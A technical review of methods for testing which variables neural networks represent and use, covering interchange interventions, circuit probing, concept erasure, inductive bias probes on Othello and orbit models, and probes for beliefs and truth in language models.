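A head's output may contain more than the class even if it forms three clusters on a plot, since there may be smaller differences inside each cluster. The plot also doesn't show which distinctions the model uses, so Quirke and colleagues ran interchange interventions on four of the models. They found that each column's signal worked as a yes-or-no variable for whether the two digits produce a carry by themselves. The models still have to recognise a sum of exactly 9 to handle long carries, but they could do this from the sum's last digit, since 9 is the only possible sum that ends in 9.

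These interventions included the within-cell control. Take 42 + 35 = 77, where the ones column adds up to 7 and produces no carry. If we replace that column's carry signal with one from 6 + 7, which does produce a carry, the tens digit of the answer should change from 7 to 8. The answer should stay the same if the replacement comes from 1 + 3, which produces no carry. In the models, swaps that changed the deciding carry changed only the answer digit that depended on it, and swaps between inputs of the same class left that digit unchanged.

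The experiments also showed that a swap can miss a variable the model uses. In a model trained on both operations, several heads carried the same information about borrowing in subtraction. Swapping one of these heads did almost nothing, but swapping the group changed the answer digit every time. A null result from a single component is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a variable, unless we also test the other components that might hold a copy.

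### Circuit probing

A probe can also read a coarse variable from a network that never computes it. For instance, if the network holds the exact count of heads, a probe can learn to compute whether the count is at least five. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) introduced circuit probing in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* to test whether part of the network itself merges the exact counts into the coarse variable.

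The method looks for a set of neurons in one layer, leaving the network's weights fixed. It trains an on-off switch for each neuron so that the neurons left on give similar outputs for inputs that share a value of the variable and different outputs for inputs that don't. A penalty keeps the set small. The researchers then save one example output for each value and assign each new output the value of the most similar example. Finally, they switch off the chosen neurons in the full network and measure how its answers change.

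Lepori and colleagues used circuit probing to distinguish between two ways a network could compute the remainder when $a^2 - b^2$ is divided by 113. It could square both numbers and subtract, or it could multiply $a + b$ by $a - b$. Circuit probing found the squares but not the sum or the difference, and linear probes and DAS gave the same result.

The methods disagreed about a network trained to compute $a^2 + b$ modulo 113. The square $b^2$ is coarser than $b$ because $b$ and $113 - b$ have the same square, but the task requires $b$, not $b^2$. Linear and nonlinear probes still predicted $b^2$ with 100% accuracy, presumably because they could read $b$ and learn to map it to its square. Circuit probing reached only 54.9%, where chance is 50%, and DAS also found no sign that the network used $b^2$.

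For $a^2$, which the task does require, the probes were accurate almost from the start of training. Circuit probing's accuracy rose gradually and passed 90% before 10,000 rounds. The network became nearly perfect on new examples only after about 17,500 rounds.

### A failed search is not absence

Wu and colleagues give two reasons why DAS can fail to find a variable that the network uses. The network may store the variable in a nonlinear form, which a rotation can't isolate, or the researchers may not have thought of the right algorithm. The Alpaca study shows that researchers may also miss a variable because they looked in the wrong place. Lepori and colleagues similarly say that circuit probing can provide evidence that a network performs a computation but not that it doesn't.

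A positive control helps, as it does with probes. If DAS finds the exact count in the coin network that receives its threshold late, but not in the original network, we can at least say that the original doesn't use the count in the same form at the places we searched.

### Several algorithms can fit one network

A successful test can be ambiguous too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The network was small enough to check every group of neurons. Both of the algorithms they tested matched it with perfect IIA, in a total of 159 distinct ways. Starting from the network instead of the algorithms, they found 85 parts that could do the task alone, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per part.

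Larger networks had more explanations, and networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer, at least up to four tasks. Méloux and colleagues suggest that finding a single explanation may not matter if the explanations we have let us predict and control what the network does. This will probably not satisfy someone who wants to know how the network really works.

Choosing between a fine and a coarse variable is often easier than choosing between complete algorithms. If replacing three heads with two never changes the output, that holds whichever algorithm we use to describe the network. We can also look for swaps on which the surviving algorithms give different outputs. Méloux and colleagues' two-input network has only four noise-free inputs, so there can be few such swaps, but the Alpaca task has a huge number of inputs.

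### Alignments that are too flexible

A more flexible transformation of the activations might find a variable that a rotation can't, but too much flexibility makes the test uninformative. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if we allow any reversible transformation, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm that does a task can be matched perfectly to every network that does it. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations, which Nikolaou and colleagues found to be almost surely true of language models. Each activation then identifies its input, so the transformation can move it to wherever the network will produce the output that the algorithm requires.

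The experiments went further than the proof by including networks that can't do the task. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and a language model has to name the recipient. Sutter and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights. On the task of comparing pairs of objects, they reached more than 80% on an untrained network.

Some signs can expose a false match. When Sutter and colleagues tested their transformation on names not seen in training, IIA was low. Rotations followed the language model's real performance more closely than the transformation did, and came near a perfect score only when the model was fully trained. Wu and colleagues had already tried DAS on a model with random weights. DAS reached at most 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer, and fell to 0% in their tests with new prompts.

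But limiting the search to rotations assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, which may be false. In the last layer of the network that compared pairs of objects, IIA for equality was much lower with rotations than with flexible transformations. This could mean that the network stores equality in a nonlinear form there, or that the flexible transformation computed equality itself. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to choose how much flexibility to allow.

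Their results also complicate the claim that this kind of network abstracts away from the separate objects. IIA for the identity of the first object stayed near 50% with every transformation they tried, but further experiments suggested that the activations still encoded the object and that the transformations were too weak to isolate it.

### Removing a direction and refitting the probe

Researchers often test whether a network uses a variable by deleting the direction that a linear probe found. If $w$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, they replace each activation $h$ with

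$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

and measure how much the network's accuracy falls. A large drop supposedly shows that the network needs the variable, and no drop that it doesn't.

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) found that this procedure usually leaves the variable in place. He deleted the probe's direction in small networks that tracked parity, rearrangements of three objects or the depth of nested brackets, and then trained a new probe on the altered activations. In one parity network, the original probe scored 0.987 and the new one 0.988. In a transformer that tracked brackets, both scored 1.000.

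For example, suppose that a network stores the same value $y$ in two places, so that $h = (y, y)$, and that the probe reads only the first. Deleting the probe's direction gives $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read the value from the second place. The network's accuracy will collapse if it also reads the first place, but won't change if it reads the second. The variable is equally available in both cases, so neither result shows whether the network needs it.

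Jiang therefore repeated the deletion, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe did better than chance or he had removed 100 of the layer's 128 directions. As a control, he removed the same number of random directions. On parity and rearrangements, the networks had lost less than 5% of their accuracy above chance when one direction was deleted. They lost 78–98% after repeated deletion in nine of the ten combinations of task and network type, and at most 4% after random deletion. The first test had made the variable seem unnecessary only because it left most of the variable intact.

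In one of the parity networks, 23 deletions reduced a new linear probe to chance but changed none of the network's answers. The information may have survived in a nonlinear form. In the larger pretrained models, Jiang often reached the deletion limit before the probe fell to chance, so those results may understate how much the models depend on the variable.

Erasing a variable can also hurt a network that doesn't use it. Lepori and colleagues erased all the linearly readable information about $b^2$ from the network that computes $a^2 + b$, and its accuracy fell even though it doesn't use $b^2$. The square is readable from $b$, so removing it also damages $b$, which the network needs. The same problem arises when we test whether a network uses a fine variable or a coarse one. If we erase the exact number of heads, we also erase whether there were at least five, so the network will fail whichever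 of the two it uses.

To avoid this, we could delete only the directions that separate counts within a cell, such as two heads from three. A new probe should then fail to separate those counts, while a probe for the cell should still work. If the network's answers get much worse than after deleting the same number of random directions, the network probably relies on the finer distinctions. If they don't, it can do the task without representing those distinctions linearly at that layer, though it may still represent them nonlinearly or at another layer.

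## Testing by further training on new tasks

Researchers often fine-tune a trained network, which means training it further on a new task. If the new task requires distinguishing values that the network has merged, a few examples shouldn't be enough for it to learn the task. Fine-tuning is therefore another way to look for a coarse variable, and it doesn't require knowing where the network stores that variable.

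### Which inputs get the same answer

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) call their version of this test the inductive bias probe in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* An inductive bias is a tendency to fill gaps in the data in one way rather than another. The test trains a network on a few examples and measures whether its guesses about the rest follow the true state of the world, such as the discs on a board. Despite its name, the probe doesn't read activations.

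For tasks with a limited number of states, the procedure is as follows:

1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Pick 100 inputs and fine-tune a copy of the network to output the labels of their states.
3. Record the copy's answers on other inputs.
4. Repeat with new labels and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.
5. Count how often pairs of inputs get the same answer.

Let $\hat{m}_D(x)$ be the answer to input $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and let $\phi(x)$ be the true state. One score, R-IB, measures whether the network respects states by treating equal ones alike. The other, D-IB, measures whether it distinguishes different ones:

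$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

With random yes-or-no labels, two different states get the same label half the time, so even a perfect network would have a D-IB of only 0.5. Vafa and colleagues therefore double both scores, then subtract 1 from R-IB, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

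Suppose that the state in the coin network after nine flips is the exact number of heads. The table shows the right answers for four sequences in four new tasks, along with the answers of two imperfect networks.

| Sequence | Heads | Right answers | Network that merges 2 and 3 heads | Network that treats all sequences as unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
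| B | 2 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| C | 3 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| D | 6 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| R-IB | | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D-IB | | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

The merging network loses points only on D-IB, because it gives A and B the same answers as C. The network in the last column has a perfect D-IB even though it has learned nothing about heads, so a high D-IB means little without a high R-IB.

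The scores depend only on whether two inputs share a state, so we don't have to choose between labels such as "black" and "mine". That choice made a big difference to the linear probes for Othello.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. When it predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 1/6,000 that of a baseline that repeats the last position.

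In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a system consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together determine how the bodies will move. When the researchers fine-tuned the network on small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of this state, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law gives this force as $F = G m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance and $G$ is a constant. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to look for the law implied by the network's predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One of them, $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, doesn't involve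 distance. When the researchers instead gave the true state to a simple nearest-neighbour method, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

The nearest-neighbour method had an advantage, though. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same path whatever its mass, but the force on it is proportional to its mass, so the path alone doesn't reveal the force. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two true forces from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. In a separate experiment on our solar system, they removed the effect of mass by scaling the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, but the predictions were still poor. The implied law was also wrong for a network trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably. Missing information about mass is therefore unlikely to fully explain the poor results.

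Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to the format of the data. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, with nothing to indicate which tokens stood for neighbouring positions. Even after the network was trained, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from its token vectors with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. A network needs accurate positions to compute distances, and it needs distances to compute forces.

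Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to make the predictions more stable. When the networks received only the last two positions, linear probes recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 and the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. With 100 positions, the $R^2$ was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough to compute the next one with Newton's equation, while a longer history lets a network fit an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler did, and continue the curve. The networks with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately.

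So a network can predict orbits very well without relying on the force, and a network that fails a test for the force may still have learned something general about orbits. However, in this simplified dataset the sun's pull at a given distance was always the same, so the planet's current position, which every network received as input, determined the force. The length of the history changed only how readable the force was, and we can't infer from that which networks used it.

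### Walking along a line and playing Othello

Vafa and colleagues also used a task with only two to five states, which are positions on a line. A walker starts at one end and at each step moves left, moves right or stays. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Keyon Vafa compares the walker to a frog that jumps between lily pads and calls out its moves. The network reads the moves and predicts the next one, which must keep the walker on the line.

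The researchers trained five kinds of network, and all five always predicted legal moves on the line with five positions. But their inductive bias scores, high on the shortest lines, fell as the number of positions grew. The transformer consistently did worst. With five positions, its R-IB was 0.483 and its D-IB 0.677, compared with 0.782 and 0.921 for an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network.

Othello was harder. The transformer's first choice of move was legal 99.9% of the time, but its scores were no better than those of an untrained transformer fine-tuned on the same small tasks:

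| Transformer | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Training the network to predict moves left its R-IB unchanged but lowered its D-IB, which measures how well it distinguishes boards. In the other four kinds of network, D-IB also fell but R-IB rose.

In ordinary games, two sequences that lead to the same board almost always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could get a high score by comparing lists of moves. To prevent this, the researchers used 210 ten-move openings that all contain the same moves and lead to the same board. These scores therefore come only from the first ten moves of the game, when there are few discs to track.

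### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping states by which next moves are legal, a grouping called the next-token partition. On the line with five positions it has three cells, because the walker can't go left from position 1 or right from position 5 but can make any move from positions 2, 3 and 4. These cells are enough to predict the next move but not later ones, since a step left takes the walker to the end of the line from position 2 but not from position 4. On lines of two or three positions, every position has its own set of legal moves, so the grouping merges none of them, which fits the high scores on the shortest lines.

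To test the idea, Vafa and colleagues calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different states with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves:

| Network | Line: same moves | Line: different moves | Gap | Othello: same moves | Othello: different moves | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.740 | 0.844 | 0.104 | 0.521 | 0.798 | 0.277 |
| LSTM | 0.873 | 0.952 | 0.079 | 0.519 | 0.610 | 0.091 |
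| Transformer | 0.626 | 0.710 | 0.084 | 0.458 | 0.625 | 0.167 |
| Mamba | 0.764 | 0.933 | 0.169 | 0.485 | 0.729 | 0.244 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.778 | 0.920 | 0.142 | 0.553 | 0.694 | 0.141 |

The RNN is a simple recurrent network, and the two Mamba models are newer designs that also carry a state forward. All ten gaps are statistically significant, so the networks treated states with the same legal moves as more alike.

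The models did not completely merge states with the same legal moves. If they had, two different boards with the same legal moves would get the same answer as often as two sequences that lead to the same board. Subtracting R-IB from 1 puts the same-board case on the same scale as the others. For the transformer on Othello, the values are 0.297 for equal boards, 0.458 for different boards with the same legal moves, and 0.625 for boards with different legal moves, so the middle group is about halfway between the other two. For the LSTM on the line, the corresponding values are 0.218, 0.873 and 0.952, so it kept positions 2, 3 and 4 almost as far apart as any others.

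Another possible, simpler explanation for the gaps is that states with the same legal moves may be more similar in other ways. Even a network that represents the full state would probably give similar answers for similar states. On the line with five positions, pairs with the same legal moves are 1.3 steps apart on average, and pairs with different legal moves are 2.3 steps apart. A fairer comparison would match pairs by distance, for example by comparing the pair of positions 2 and 3 with the pair 1 and 2. In Othello, we could match pairs of boards by the number of squares on which they differ.

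In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the whole Othello board. The predicted boards were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently had the same legal moves as the true ones. We would expect this from a network that represents just enough of the board to find the next move. But many discs have no effect on the legal moves, so some errors would leave those moves unchanged by chance. To interpret the result, we would need to know how often the legal moves stay the same when the same number of errors is made on randomly chosen squares.

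Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, tested the same idea with linear probes on a transformer trained on Othello. At every layer, the probes did better on squares that affect the legal next moves than on squares that don't, and the difference grew with depth. The probes still did better than chance on the squares that don't affect the legal next moves.

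Their explanation concerns how training changes the activations at a given move. They divide the gradient, which determines how each training step adjusts the weights, into three parts:

$$\nabla L = \nabla L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla L_{\text{shared}}$$

The direct part comes from using these activations to predict the next move. The pre-cached part comes from later predictions, which also use them. The shared part arises because the network uses the same weights at every position, so a computation it learns for one position also runs at the others. For squares that don't affect the next move, Rofin and colleagues found that the direct part made no measurable contribution, while the other two made positive contributions. This would explain why the network still represents such squares, but less well.

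### Slow to learn or absent

Fine-tuning measures what a network can learn easily from a few examples, which may be less than what it contains. When Vafa and colleagues used 500 examples for each task instead of 100, the Othello transformer's D-IB rose from 0.624 to 0.853. Its R-IB fell from 0.703 to 0.578, so part of the change came from treating all inputs as less related. But they also fine-tuned networks to judge whether the board had more black or white discs, which depends on every disc. A transformer that had learned Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an untrained one. A network that had lost all information about discs irrelevant to the next move would probably not have had such a large advantage.

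One reason a variable can be hard to learn is that it takes up very little of the activity. Suppose that an activation is $sz$, where $z$ is a variable with variance 1 and $s$ is its scale, and that we train a new weight $w$ to predict $z$ from it. The prediction is $cz$, with $c = ws$, and training should bring $c$ to 1. With squared error and step size $\eta$, each step of ordinary gradient descent changes $c$ by

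$$\Delta c = \eta\, s^2 (1 - c)$$

If the scale is a tenth as large, learning takes about a hundred times as many steps. A linear probe fitted by least squares finds the right weight immediately at either scale.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, trained small networks to predict sequences from a process with known hidden states. They then trained the networks on a choice that depended on only one part of the hidden state, and measured how quickly a new linear readout could learn the other part. The readout took longer when that other part made up a smaller share of the network's activity. When the part's variance had fallen two-hundredfold, learning was as slow as on an untrained network, even though a linear probe still recovered the part with an $R^2$ of 0.93.

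So a network may do no better than an untrained one on new tasks and still contain the variable in a linearly readable form. In this experiment the researchers froze the network and trained only the readout, while Vafa and colleagues trained the networks further, so the size of the effect might differ.

Fine-tuning can also change which variables a network uses. After Li, Zheng and colleagues trained a transformer on labeled examples of the choice, some information that the choice didn't require was still 98% as readable as before, but differences in the unneeded part of the hidden state affected the network's decisions only 15% as strongly. The information disappeared only under long training with a strong penalty on large weights, and only if neither the reward nor next-token prediction depended on it. A fine-tuned copy's answers are therefore not always a good guide to what the original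 network used.

### How the results can fit together

There is strong evidence that networks trained on Othello represent the board. Linear probes recover it almost perfectly with the right labels, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* recounts that editing the activations along the probe's directions changes the moves the network predicts. Linear probes can also read some distinctions that training did not require. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) used them to distinguish three kinds of illegal move (onto an occupied square, without trapping any discs, and out of turn), although the network had only seen legal games.

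Language models also represent more than they need to predict the next token. In most of the hidden processes that Balcells and colleagues studied, the belief state contains information that the next-token probabilities leave out, and linear probes could read more than those probabilities from the activations. In the one type of process where the belief state and the next-token probabilities are equivalent, the probes found nothing extra. Replacing the belief state in the activations with an unrelated one made the models' predictions much worse, so the models appear to use the belief state.

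These findings are compatible with the fine-tuning results if a network represents the full state but most of its activity, especially in the last layers, represents whatever affects the next token. A linear probe trained on plenty of data could then read the whole state. A copy of the network fine-tuned on 100 examples would mostly rely on the larger differences in activity, and so would treat boards with the same legal moves as similar. This explanation is plausible, but it is unproven because the evidence comes from different networks.

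We could test this on the same Othello network. We would choose pairs of boards that have the same legal moves now but different ones later, and match them with pairs that differ on as many squares but have different current legal moves. We would first test whether a probe can distinguish boards with the same legal moves. We would then perform an interchange intervention between two such boards, followed by the same continuation, to see whether the difference affects later moves. Finally, we could freeze the network, enlarge only the directions that distinguish these boards, and train a new readout on a few examples.

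| What the network does with boards that have the same legal moves | Within-cell test | Later moves after a swap | Learning from few examples | The same, with the directions enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges them | Chance | Unchanged | Treats them alike | No directions to enlarge |
| Represents the difference faintly and doesn't use it | Above chance | Unchanged | Treats them alike | Distinguishes them |
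| Represents the difference faintly and uses it | Above chance | Changed | Treats them alike | Distinguishes them |
| Represents the difference strongly | Above chance | Depends on use | Distinguishes them | Distinguishes them |

The swap would have to cover the earlier positions too, since a transformer can look back at them.

### Training objectives that change the merging

If networks merge states because the next token doesn't distinguish them, a different training objective might prevent the merging. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called NextLat. The transformer learns to predict the next token and also to produce final-layer activations $h_t$ from which a small extra network, given the next token, can predict the next activations, $h_{t+1}$.

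They proved that if both predictions are perfect, $h_t$ contains all the information in the history about future tokens. We can get the probabilities of the next token from $h_t$, and for each possible token we can get $h_{t+1}$, which gives the probabilities of the token after that, and so on. Two boards with the same legal moves now but different ones later therefore could not have the same $h_t$. This makes $h_t$ sufficient but not necessarily minimal, since activations that recorded the whole history would also allow both predictions to be perfect.

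Teoh and colleagues trained transformers on random taxi routes through Manhattan. They checked how often a network gave the same directions after two different routes to the same intersection, given the same destination. The rate was 65% with ordinary training and 71% with NextLat. This test measures whether a network merges histories that it should merge, so it doesn't show that NextLat prevents too much merging. Their results on children's stories are more relevant. Linear probes predicted words up to 20 tokens ahead better from the final layer of a NextLat network than from that of an ordinary one, with no loss on the next token. On a larger model with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose only from 58.8% to 59.2%, and the model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

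Training a network to predict several future tokens at once is an alternative, but it can also cause merging. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes networks trained on paths through a graph. As the networks were trained to predict further ahead, they gave more probability to illegal shortcuts that led towards the same later point as a legal step, apparently because the shared future made the two steps look alike.

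We could also train a network to output the full state alongside its predictions. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, did this with chess by training some networks together with a linear probe for the board. They then played against each network, choosing legal moves that made an illegal reply as likely as possible. Networks trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97.2% of these matches with ordinary training and 97.6% with the added board training. In most of their networks, the board that the probe read had no causal role in predicting the next move, so training can evidently make the full state readable without making the network use it.

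## Probing for beliefs and goals

People who rely on an AI system want to know what it believes and what it is trying to achieve. Researchers can use probes to look for both, but training a probe requires labels, and nobody can look up a language model's beliefs or goals. The problem is easier for an agent in a small simulated world, because we can calculate what it should believe given everything it has observed.

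### Agents in a maze and on a mountain

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. In one environment, a T-shaped maze, the agent's first observation showed whether a treasure lay up or down from the crossroads, and the agent had to remember this along the whole corridor. In another, the agent climbed a mountain and observed only a noisy measurement of its altitude. The researchers computed the belief state after each step and estimated how many bits of information the network's activations contained about it.

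Networks with more information about the belief state tended to earn more reward. The correlation was 0.82 in a maze with a 50-step corridor and 0.59 on the mountain. The maze has 51 positions and two possible places for the treasure, so the belief state contains at most $\log_2 102$, or 6.67 bits. The best networks had about 6.5 bits of information about it, and none with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

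Choosing the right moves takes far less information. If the agent can see when it has reached the crossroads, it only needs to know whether it is there and which way to turn, which is about 1.1 bits. But the researchers trained the networks to predict the total reward that would follow each move, discounting rewards by 2% per step of delay. The correct prediction for the best move rises from about 1.5 at the start of the corridor to 4 at the crossroads, so it depends on the agent's position. A network trained only to choose moves could ignore the agent's position, and a probe for position might then fail even if the agent always found the treasure.

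Lambrechts and colleagues also tested whether the networks drop information they don't need. They added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the rewards, and gave the agent noisy measurements of them. During training, the networks gained information about the relevant variables and lost information about the irrelevant ones, in both the maze and mountain tasks. In the maze, both trends continued long after the agent had learned the best moves. But with four irrelevant variables, the network still held more bits about them than about the relevant ones.

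Part of the reason is that there was more to know about the four drifting quantities. Information about the treasure and the agent's position can't exceed 6.67 bits, whereas the drifting quantities can supply much more, so the network could discard most of the information about them and still hold more than it held about the treasure and position. It did retain some of that information, so a probe for one of the drifting quantities might well have succeeded, but this would not have shown that the agent needed that quantity.

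### A belief or a copy of the evidence

A network can hold a lot of information about the belief state without having computed it. The observations determine the correct belief, so a network that just stored every observation would hold as much information about the belief state as one that computed it.

Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, designed a test for this problem. Suppose that two instruments measure the same quantity, with readings $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and error variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. If the errors are normally distributed and we know nothing else, our belief should be a normal distribution with

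$$\mu = \frac{\mu_1/\sigma_1^2 + \mu_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}$$

With error variances of 1, readings of 10 and 14 give a belief with mean 12 and variance 0.5, and so do readings of 11 and 13. A network that had replaced the readings with the belief could no longer distinguish these two cases, but a network that had copied the readings could.

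Kalburge and Lengyel trained networks on three tasks. In cue combination, two groups of 50 simulated neurons respond to the same quantity, and the network estimates it. The strength of each group's response varies from trial to trial, and a stronger response is more reliable. In coordinate transformation, the groups respond to two different quantities, and the network estimates their sum. In Kalman filtering, a recurrent network with 13 units tracks a changing quantity over 40 noisy measurements. The only training objective in all three tasks was to reduce the squared error of the network's estimates.

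Earlier researchers concluded that networks like these represent beliefs. They took the hidden layer of a network trained on two cues, built it into a larger network with a third cue, and found that the larger network combined all three cues optimally. Kalburge and Lengyel point out that a "copycat" layer, which only passes on its inputs, would do equally well. They use the term "readout fallacy" for concluding that a network computed a belief because the belief can be decoded from its activations. Decoding shows only that the activations contain enough information to compute the belief.

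Their alternative, the functional information bottleneck, also tests whether the activations are minimal, but uses probes instead of estimates of mutual information. A network meets the strong criterion if nonlinear probes can recover the belief, but not the inputs, from its activations. It meets the weak criterion if a linear probe can recover the belief from directions that leave out irrelevant details, even if those details remain elsewhere in the activations. For comparison, the researchers ran the same probes on a copycat network and on one they built to encode only the belief.

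| Task | Can a probe recover the belief? | Can a probe recover the inputs? | Is the belief linearly readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue combination | Yes | About as well as from the copycat | Yes, but also in the copycat |
| Coordinate transformation | Yes | About as well as from the copycat | More than in the copycat, less than in the constructed network |
| Kalman filtering | Less well than from either comparison network | Less well for older measurements, but better than from an ideal filter | Little sign of it |

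No network met the strong criterion, and none clearly met the weak one. For coordinate transformation, the gap between linear and nonlinear probes was about the same as in untrained networks. The Kalman result held even with five units, which are too few to store all the measurements the best estimate depends on.

Small initial weights, which encourage merging in van Rossem and Saxe's account, made little difference. *Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* (2025), a shorter report on the first two tasks, found some compression early in training on the coordinate transformation task, but the compression soon disappeared.

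In the first two tasks, the networks did not need to represent the full belief. The estimate with the smallest squared error is the mean of the belief, so a network that answers only once never has to represent the variance. In one condition, the researchers trained networks on weak responses and tested them on stronger ones, and the cue-combination network ended up with roughly the right mean but the same uncertainty on every trial. A probe for uncertainty would fail on this network because the network represents a coarser variable that is enough for its training task. The Kalman result is more surprising, since a network that tracks a changing quantity has to determine how much weight to give each new measurement.

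The strong criterion is hard to apply to language models. Nikolaou and colleagues found that a transformer's activations almost surely determine its whole input, so in principle some probe could always recover the evidence. The weak criterion and tests of use are more informative for these models.

### What would count as a belief in a language model

*Are language models rational?*, a 2024 philosophy paper, distinguishes beliefs from other representations by their standard of correctness, which is truth. A representation of what people usually write, by contrast, is correct if people do usually write it, even if what they write is false.

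*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that a representation can meet to varying degrees. Accuracy means that the probe gets settled facts right. Coherence means that its readings are consistent, so a statement and its negation get opposite values and rephrasing a statement doesn't change its value. Uniformity means that the same probe works across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Use means that the model's output depends on the representation in the way we would expect of a belief.

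Accuracy is the easiest standard to test, but also the easiest to meet by accident, because researchers have to test it on undisputed statements, for which "true" coincides with "accepted by scientists" and "believed by most Westerners". Herrmann and Levinstein earlier tested probes that other researchers had trained on simple statements. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to 40–60% when they added negated sentences, even when the training data included some negations. Coherence alone doesn't solve the problem, because "believed by most Westerners" is also fairly coherent.

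A model trained to predict text has an obvious use for a variable such as "commonly asserted". It is not a coarser version of truth, because each of the two separates statements that the other merges:

| Statement | True | Commonly asserted |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | Yes |
| Penguins can fly | No | No |
| People use only a tenth of their brains | No | Yes |
| 8,633 is 89 times 97 | Yes | No |

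A probe trained on statements like the first two could learn either variable and score perfectly. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges that truth probes probably capture the overlap between fact and widely accepted belief. The labels can also be too coarse. A probe with only "true" and "false" has to assign one of them even to statements the model has no information about. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third label, "neither", and reports that common linear probes don't find a reliable direction for truth.

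### True or commonly asserted

Popular misconceptions give the clearest evidence that probes can detect more than how popular a claim is. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested methods for telling right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of such misconceptions. Methods based on the model's output scored 0.44–0.64, because models confidently repeat the errors, while supervised probes scored 0.80–0.94. So the activations distinguish correct answers from popular mistakes better than the output does. On three sets of ordinary questions, the two approaches did about equally well. A probe trained on questions like TruthfulQA's could partly learn how their correct answers are worded, so success on TruthfulQA by a probe trained only on everyday facts would be stronger evidence.

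Other results suggest that familiarity matters. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements by adding typos, negating them, changing the word order or translating them into French and Spanish. On simple statements, probes for one Llama model had an AUROC of at least 0.96 before the changes. The more unusual the altered text was for the model, the lower the probes scored, even when the researchers trained new probes on that text. We would expect this if the probes detected whether a statement resembles something people write. But the model's own answers to "true or false?" also got worse, and more steeply, so the probes' scores may have fallen because the model was less able to determine whether the altered statements were true.

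The same ambiguity affects a finding in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) that truth probes generalise much less well when a statement takes a few more steps of computation to check. Few people have written down the product of 89 and 97, so a model can't rely on familiarity to judge a statement about it, but the model also may not have done the multiplication by the layer we probe. To separate the two explanations, we could test only statements that the model judges correctly, and match the true and false ones for how often people assert them in writing.

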